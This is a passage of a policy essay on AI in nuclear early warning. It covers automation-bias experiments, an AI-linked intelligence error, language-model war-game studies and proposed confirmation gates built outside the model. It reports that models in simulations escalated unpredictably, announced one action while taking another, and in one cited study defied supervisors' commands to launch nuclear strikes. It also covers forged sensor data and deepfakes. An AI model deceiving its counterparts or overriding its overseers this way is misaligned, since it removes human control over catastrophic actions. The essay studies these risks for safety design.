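In 1979 and 1980 officers recognised the false alarms by checking data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Falcone and colleagues describe a fictional technical sergeant in 2028 who used to check warnings against the raw data and the sensor's settings. New machine-learning tools have now made the raw data inaccessible, and he has less than two minutes to report. bidt, a Bavarian research institute, describes the same problem in *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems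 in missile defence*, writing that the staff "can only believe what the machine delivers."

Experiments support the worry about automation bias, although none of those below tested officers in a nuclear warning centre. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked civilians to tell enemies from allies in briefly shown images and decide whether to fire on them in a simulated drone mission. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the robot's advice to about 50 per cent after it. They could check the advice against little more than their memory of an image, so their position resembled that of an operator without raw data.

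Knowledge of artificial intelligence may help people use it well, but a little knowledge can lead them to rely on it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an artificial intelligence system. People who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course for warning officers could therefore be worse than none if it gave them confidence without experience of the system's failures.

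Access to correct data is also not enough to prevent errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about two in five of the problems it failed to mention, while students without one missed very few. When the aid wrongly told students to act, about two-thirds of responses followed it, even though the gauges were completely reliable and showed nothing wrong. Warning officers have far more training than students, and in 1980 they trusted the sensors over the display, but SAC's crews had already started their engines by then.

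Military operators have made fatal mistakes with automated systems. Messmer cites the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were supervising it. Its operators, like warning officers, had very little time to judge a fast-moving threat.

A more recent case occurred in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, when American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship that an intelligence report falsely said was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. CNN reported the story based on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used artificial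 intelligence again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report.

Officials treated the report as ordinary intelligence, and military aircraft were already in the air when a closer reading revealed how the analyst had produced it. The standard format had removed the signs that might have made readers cautious, much as the June 1980 fault sent out false numbers formatted as a real warning. In both cases someone checked the original information before anything irreversible happened. In a missile alarm there might be only a few minutes for that check, and its omission would be harder to notice if nobody knew that a chatbot had written the summary.

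### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) also tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, five models each played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. The countries could negotiate, trade, arm themselves or attack, including with nuclear weapons. Some games began peacefully and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They rarely used nuclear weapons, and the model that used them most often had not received the usual training to follow instructions safely.

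Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models could announce one action and take another, and they often reasoned about how much to believe each other. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but full strategic attacks were rare. No model gave way or surrendered, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more in games with a known deadline. This is a concern for anyone who wants a model's advice within minutes.

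These numbers do not estimate how likely a model would be to recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. The models had only the information provided in the game, no lives were at stake, and the rules rewarded success against the opponent. Interpreting the results also requires knowing how people would have played. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario.

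None of the three studies was designed to test an unconfirmed warning. Payne's game comes closest, because an action sometimes turned out more severe than the one the model had chosen. But those accidents had real consequences inside the game, whereas a false alarm reports an attack that has not happened. A direct test could give a model the displays and sensor readings from June 1980, then vary the time remaining and whether the model could delay its answer. It would show whether the model detected the disagreement between sources and whether a deadline made it stop checking.

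### Fabricated voices, images and video

Fabricated media can reach leaders without passing through the sensors. bidt warns that an attacker could use deepfakes, realistic imitations of a person's face or voice, to impersonate a superior in a conference about an alarm. American conferences use secure networks, which would make this difficult, but the participants may not know one another. In the 1977 exercise, President Carter did not know some of the people advising him. In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.

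An easier route is through the news and social media that leaders and their staff follow during a crisis. A fabricated speech or a video of missiles leaving their bases could persuade officers that an attack was likely before any sensor reported one. A weak or ambiguous sensor report would then seem much more convincing, even though the sensors were working exactly as before. In the earlier crisis example, most of the confidence in a single satellite report came from beliefs about the enemy's intentions, which a forgery could change.

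A convincing fake video of a nuclear explosion would be easier to disprove, because satellites would have recorded no flash and ground sensors no shock. Once leaders expect forgeries, however, an attacker could claim that real evidence is fake, and a president who has only video and voices to go on might believe the claim for long enough to matter.

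## Can a confirmation requirement govern AI-assisted warning?

Governments have mostly responded to the risks of artificial intelligence in nuclear command by promising that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise sets no standard for the evidence behind the decision, so a president who keeps it can still order a launch because of a false alarm. A confirmation requirement sets such a standard by blocking the next step until there is independent proof of an attack, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

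### Human approval and independent evidence

A state can satisfy either rule while breaking the other.

| | Independent evidence of an attack | No independent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person decides | A president orders retaliation after a confirmed explosion | A president orders a launch because one model has turned faulty data into a convincing warning |
| No person decides | Perimeter launches automatically after sensing an explosion, as Korobushin described | Software launches missiles on its own reading of the sensors |

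A president can control the launch decision and still start a war by trusting a faulty warning. An automatic system could wait for an explosion as confirmation of an attack, but nobody could stop it from retaliating if the explosion was an accident.

Human approval also filters out far fewer false alarms than a second sensor does. In the earlier peacetime example, only about 0.1 per cent of the satellites' alarms were real. Suppose a duty officer reviews every alarm, passes on 99 per cent of the real ones and rejects half of the false ones. Only 0.2 per cent of the alarms he passes on would be real. If he rejected nine out of ten false alarms, the share would rise to about 1 per cent. Of the alarms confirmed by an independent radar, about 50 per cent would be real. An officer who could see the radar data would do much better, but most of the improvement would come from the radar.

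Sensors can show that a warhead exploded, but a person still has to judge who was responsible and whether retaliation would do any good.

### Where the gates could go

Strategic Air Command's 1980 rule that officers compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data was a confirmation gate. A warning system that uses artificial intelligence could have such gates at three points. The design below is hypothetical, and its figures for how long each gate would take come mostly from Blair's timeline of a Russian attack with land-based missiles.

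| | Before an AI output raises the alert level | Before a launch option goes to the leader | Before crews carry out an order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence required | Direct sensor data that match the AI output | Infrared and radar detections that agree on the number of missiles and roughly where they came from | A confirmed nuclear explosion where and when a tracked missile was due |
| Source that must bypass the model | The sensor's direct feed, read by an officer or by rule-based software | Radar tracks, processed by software with no access to the satellite result | Explosion sensors with their own processing and their own link to the crews |
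| Default if the evidence never comes | The alert level stays the same, and officers mark the report unconfirmed | The leader hears the warning and can order protective steps or a delayed strike, but staff offer no immediate launch | The order lapses at a set time |
| Cost | About 1 minute, or up to 6 if the sources disagree | Up to 6 minutes | 6 to 11 minutes for an immediate launch, none for a strike three hours later |

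#### Raising the alert level

The estimate of one to six minutes comes from the time officers took to check the false alarm of November 1979. On Blair's timeline, the warning teams already have three minutes between the satellite's detection and their report, so a quick comparison might add no delay.

This gate should cover the alert level of the nuclear forces but not cheap precautions, such as moving the president to a safer place.

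The American system already has routes that could bypass a faulty model. According to Hayes, the 2011 Strategic Command instruction lists army-style mobile ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that could each receive data directly from up to three warning satellites and process it locally. A fault in the satellites would affect these stations too, but they could expose an error introduced at the control station in Colorado. Under the instruction's "voice tell" procedure, staff at the sensor sites read out their data by phone if the data lines or the computers in Cheyenne Mountain fail. The same call could be used to check a model's output while the computers are still working, as long as the staff aren't reading from a copy of the same model.

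#### Offering a launch option

On Blair's timeline, the president hears the options for retaliation before the radars report, but this gate would delay the options until after that report. If the radar report came at minute 15, the president would have about two minutes to choose an immediate launch, instead of seven. A submarine-launched missile that reaches Washington in 5 to 10 minutes might hit before the gate opened.

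That is a serious drawback, and it is why this gate does not cover the delayed order. A president who fears dying in the next few minutes could still order a strike for three hours later, and that order would have to pass the last gate before anyone carried it out.

Two machine-learning models can make the same errors, so one way to keep the radar evidence independent is to use machine learning to interpret the infrared data but keep older, rule-based software for the radar, even if that software is slightly less accurate.

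In the United States, a confirmation requirement can control what staff bring to the president, but the president still has the legal authority to order a launch without confirmation.

#### Carrying out an order

The last gate turns an immediate launch on warning into a launch after detonation. The length of the delay depends on how many launch steps the crews have completed in advance. The gate would not hold up a delayed order, because in a real attack the explosions would come hours before the strike was due. After a false alarm, it would also stop the strike even if the cancellation was lost.

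None of these gates should depend on the model following instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on 12 language models, in which models went against their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes in simulations. These models were making decisions in a game, not classifying missiles, but the result is a good reason not to rely on an instruction such as "wait for the radar". The block has to be outside the model, for example in a separate device or with an officer who holds part of the launch code.

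### Five cases

#### Both types of sensor deceived

Suppose a third country tries to start a war between the United States and Russia by inserting data showing a false attack into the American warning network. If the false data enter after the sensors, the direct feeds will show no missiles and the alert level will not change. If the deception reaches the satellites and radars themselves, the first two gates will open and the president will see a warning that every check supports.

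Only the last gate, which requires detected explosions, would still work, because nothing would explode. To defeat it, the attacker would also have to fake nuclear flashes at the predicted times and places on sensors with separate processing. Crews would have to get the explosion data from those sensors and never from a computer's list of impacts, because such a list was false in June 1980.

This case shows the danger of applying the last gate only to delayed orders. A president who chose an immediate launch would pass every gate that applied and start a nuclear war because of a forgery.

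#### Sensors lost in a crisis

A requirement for radar confirmation cannot be met if the radar is not working. An attacker who knew the rule could disable the radars first, and the defender would lose the chance to launch its silo missiles before impact. The rule could count a failed radar as evidence of attack, as Blair says NORAD did in a crisis, but then a power cut or sabotage could satisfy the requirement.

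It would be safer to name substitute sources in advance. The 2011 instruction contains similar rules for ordinary warning. Regional units must immediately report any outage that they expect to last more than two minutes, with its cause and the likely time of repair. If a catastrophe disables both of the main ground sites for strategic warning, a backup takes over under prewritten rules for releasing and classifying reports. A gate could keep the same standard of proof but list other sources that may meet it, such as another radar with a view of the same missiles, or an aircraft that can contact the silent site, as a B-52 contacted Thule in 1961.

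If no substitute is available, the state has to wait for an explosion. In the earlier crisis example, an attack was still about 83 per cent likely when a radar that an enemy might have blinded detected nothing. That is frightening, but well below the example threshold of 99 per cent. If an attack would destroy most of a state's forces, its threshold would be lower and the requirement to wait would be much harder to defend.

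#### One real explosion of unknown origin

The last gate requires a tracked missile due at the place and time of the explosion, because a bomb hidden in a lorry would satisfy a rule that required only a nuclear explosion. A lorry bomb has no track, so the gate would stay closed even during a false missile warning, unless the false track led to the same city at the same minute.

The requirement doesn't solve the case of a single missile launched from a submarine. The missile's track would match the explosion, so a delayed order against Russia would go ahead even if the submarine belonged to another country. The order could instead require a launch site on Russian territory, or a second explosion. Waiting for a second explosion would add little delay in a large attack, because hundreds of warheads would land within minutes of one another. In a small attack, a second explosion might never come,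 and the order would lapse. That seems the right default, because a country that has lost one city still has nearly all its weapons and can take days to find out who was responsible.

#### A real attack that kills the leaders

If the first missile kills the president before any order goes out, a successor has to decide, and the gates make no difference. The case is harder if the president orders a delayed strike on warning and then dies. The explosion that kills the president also provides the evidence the last gate requires, so that gate should open and the surviving forces should retaliate.

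The report of the explosion still has to reach the crews through a damaged network. If it doesn't, the order lapses and a real attack goes unanswered. The gate therefore replaces the danger of a lost cancellation with that of a lost confirmation. Sending the explosion data by several routes would reduce this danger but not eliminate it.

The earlier deterrence example shows roughly how much deterrence a gate might sacrifice. For a mostly survivable force, launch on warning gave a 97 per cent chance of retaliation after an attack and a 3 per cent chance without one, a difference of 94 points. If the gate blocked every mistaken launch but also 5 per cent of genuine ones, the difference would fall to about 92 points. Deterrence would be slightly weaker, but the state would avoid a 3 per cent risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If the gate blocked a third of genuine launches, the difference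 would fall to about 65 points, and the trade-off would look much worse.

#### Pressure to waive the gate

In peacetime, the 2011 instruction required an operator at a regional warning unit to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to release a missile report. This "two action release" guarded against sending a report by accident. Hayes stresses that it is different from the two-person rule, because one operator performs both actions. In a crisis or a war, the unit could switch to a single action "at the site commander's discretion".

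The rule applied only to regional warning, which puts speed ahead of avoiding false reports. The passages Hayes quotes contain no similar waiver for attacks on North America. The second press also added no evidence, so dropping it didn't make any report less well founded.

The precedent is still discouraging. The second action can hardly have taken more than a few seconds, yet the instruction let a local commander remove it when a mistaken report would be most dangerous. There would be far more pressure to remove a confirmation step that adds six minutes.

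Who may waive the gate therefore matters as much as the gate. The commander of a warning site is a poor choice because commanders are under pressure to report quickly. The 2011 instruction handles changes to the warning system's design and procedures differently, through formal review boards. These boards are probably too slow to act during an alarm, which is an advantage here. A board could decide in peacetime which substitutes to accept and for how long, and the staff on duty could not add to the list.

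A president could still override a written rule. Engineers could prevent this by building the confirmation requirement into the launch equipment, so that no missile could launch without a signal from the explosion sensors. But if those sensors failed, they could block retaliation after a real attack, and no one could correct the failure. To guard against this, a state would have to give someone the power to bypass the requirement, and a frightened leader could then use that power on a false alarm.

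### What governments have promised

The main public commitments all concern human control. The wording of the American law comes from AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an unofficial copy of a section of the annual defence authorisation act.

| Commitment | Key wording | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use | Executive policy, which a president can change |
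| British defence policy on AI, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Government policy |
| Joint paper by Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Political statement |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement, not a treaty |
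| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in an enacted law |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | Recommendation |

None of this wording requires independent evidence of an attack before a decision.

The commitments also cover different stages. Biden and Xi spoke only about the decision to use nuclear weapons, so each country remains free to use artificial intelligence for the warning that leads to it. The 2025 act refers to people carrying out the president's decisions. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links the act's policy to the position of Biden and China, but a state could meet either commitment while breaking the other, for example by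 keeping human crews in the silos but letting artificial intelligence decide to launch.

The 2022 American review and the joint paper go furthest toward covering warning, because both use the word "informing" and warning informs the decision. But an officer who reads out a model's output without checking it could still count as a human in the loop. The 2022 review's current standing is also uncertain, because in March 2026 Elbridge Colby called the 2018 review sufficient, and that review predates the pledge.

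#### American law after fiscal 2025

The 2025 section says that the use of artificial intelligence "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, but it names no procedure, test or penalty. It also supports using the technology to strengthen the security of early-warning networks, so Congress was trying to permit artificial intelligence in warning while protecting human action at the final step.

The act for fiscal 2026 seems to have added little on this subject. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers missiles, bombers and warhead programmes but mentions no rule on artificial intelligence in nuclear command. LawAI's commentary on the same act highlights a steering committee on the future of artificial intelligence and a framework for assessing models. Both accounts are selective, so they could have left out a minor provision.

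Congress was considering a stronger rule in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would prohibit using artificial intelligence for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the measure as "essentially" a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

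The House approach might cover systems used earlier in the process, closer to the warning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House draft would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. Software that recommends a launch option would fit that description. A program that only classifies missiles might not, although its output could influence the president more than any recommendation.

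Neither version had become law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, while the Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire if Congress passes no final act before 3 January 2027.

Even a strict ban on artificial intelligence in nuclear decisions could miss some of the software that affects them. Saltini and colleagues note that most American nuclear command systems also support conventional missions. A conventional command could therefore install a new AI model in a shared sensor network without anyone treating it as a nuclear decision system.

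#### International commitments

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, and the United States and Russia voted against the 2025 one. A 2026 resolution would have the same limited force, but it could still be useful if it asked states to publish their rules on evidence as well as on human control.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on artificial intelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. It is unclear whether the dialogue will cover nuclear command. The channel could help during a false alarm if officers were allowed to use it to ask about a suspected launch, but the agreement doesn't oblige either country to wait for an answer.

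Messmer suggests extending the agreement between Biden and Xi to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make separate national statements if a joint one is too difficult. Either could include a commitment on evidence, such as never treating the output of a single AI system as confirmation of an attack. This would leave open whether a country launches on warning, so countries that disagree about that could all accept it.

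### Could anyone verify a gate?

Arms control inspectors usually check things they can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for artificial intelligence. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a neural network, but their methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

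A confirmation gate is easier to check than a model's behaviour because an inspector could do it without understanding the model. The inspector would need to establish that the required evidence reaches the gate by a route the model can't alter, and that the next step can't proceed without it. In principle, a host country could demonstrate this by feeding a simulated attack into its warning system and showing that the launch equipment stays locked until a simulated explosion signal arrives.

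Nuclear-armed states are very unlikely to allow the demonstration, because it would show an enemy which sensors to blind and which message to forge. It would also prove little about how the system would work the next day, since technicians could install a bypass after the inspectors left. Satellite photographs can show that a country has radars, but not that its officers wait for radar confirmation before launching.

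Checks within a country are more realistic. Members of Congress and auditors with security clearances could examine the gate's wiring and test records without revealing them to an enemy. The Senate's 2027 draft would create a database of failures and near misses for autonomous weapons and military AI, and require tests against adversaries that adapt. If these rules covered warning software, they could produce data on how often two military models make the same mistake, which nobody has published. But Liang points out that the Pentagon office responsible for the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

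Even without outside verification, a declared gate would reduce the danger of a mistaken launch by the country that adopted it. It would give engineers a requirement to design for and a duty officer a reason to resist a superior who wanted to skip the check. Phillips and Starr made a similar case for their own rule, but they also thought verification undesirable. The main limitation of a declaration is that it can't persuade an enemy to relax, because a planner in Moscow or Beijing would have to assume that the United States might waive the gate.

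How much a government should declare depends on the confirmation rule. It loses almost nothing by announcing that no AI output alone will raise its alert level. Announcing that launch options require radar confirmation gives an enemy a reason to attack the radars, so it makes sense only for a state that could do without them. Publicly requiring a confirmed explosion before a delayed strike could strengthen deterrence if the enemy believes the crews will receive the confirmation. In each case the government can publish the principle and keep the sensors, thresholds and substitutes secret.

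Hayes wants states to go further and share their warning procedures with one another, which he considers a minimum step towards avoiding nuclear war. He notes that the terms in the American instruction are unknown to the country's adversaries and often to its allies. Outsiders can learn from the instruction even though they cannot verify it. Even the censored version revealed that a regional commander could drop a safeguard in a crisis. A Russian or Chinese officer who read that could ask the Americans about it, and could check his own country's procedures for a similar rule, which probably exists.
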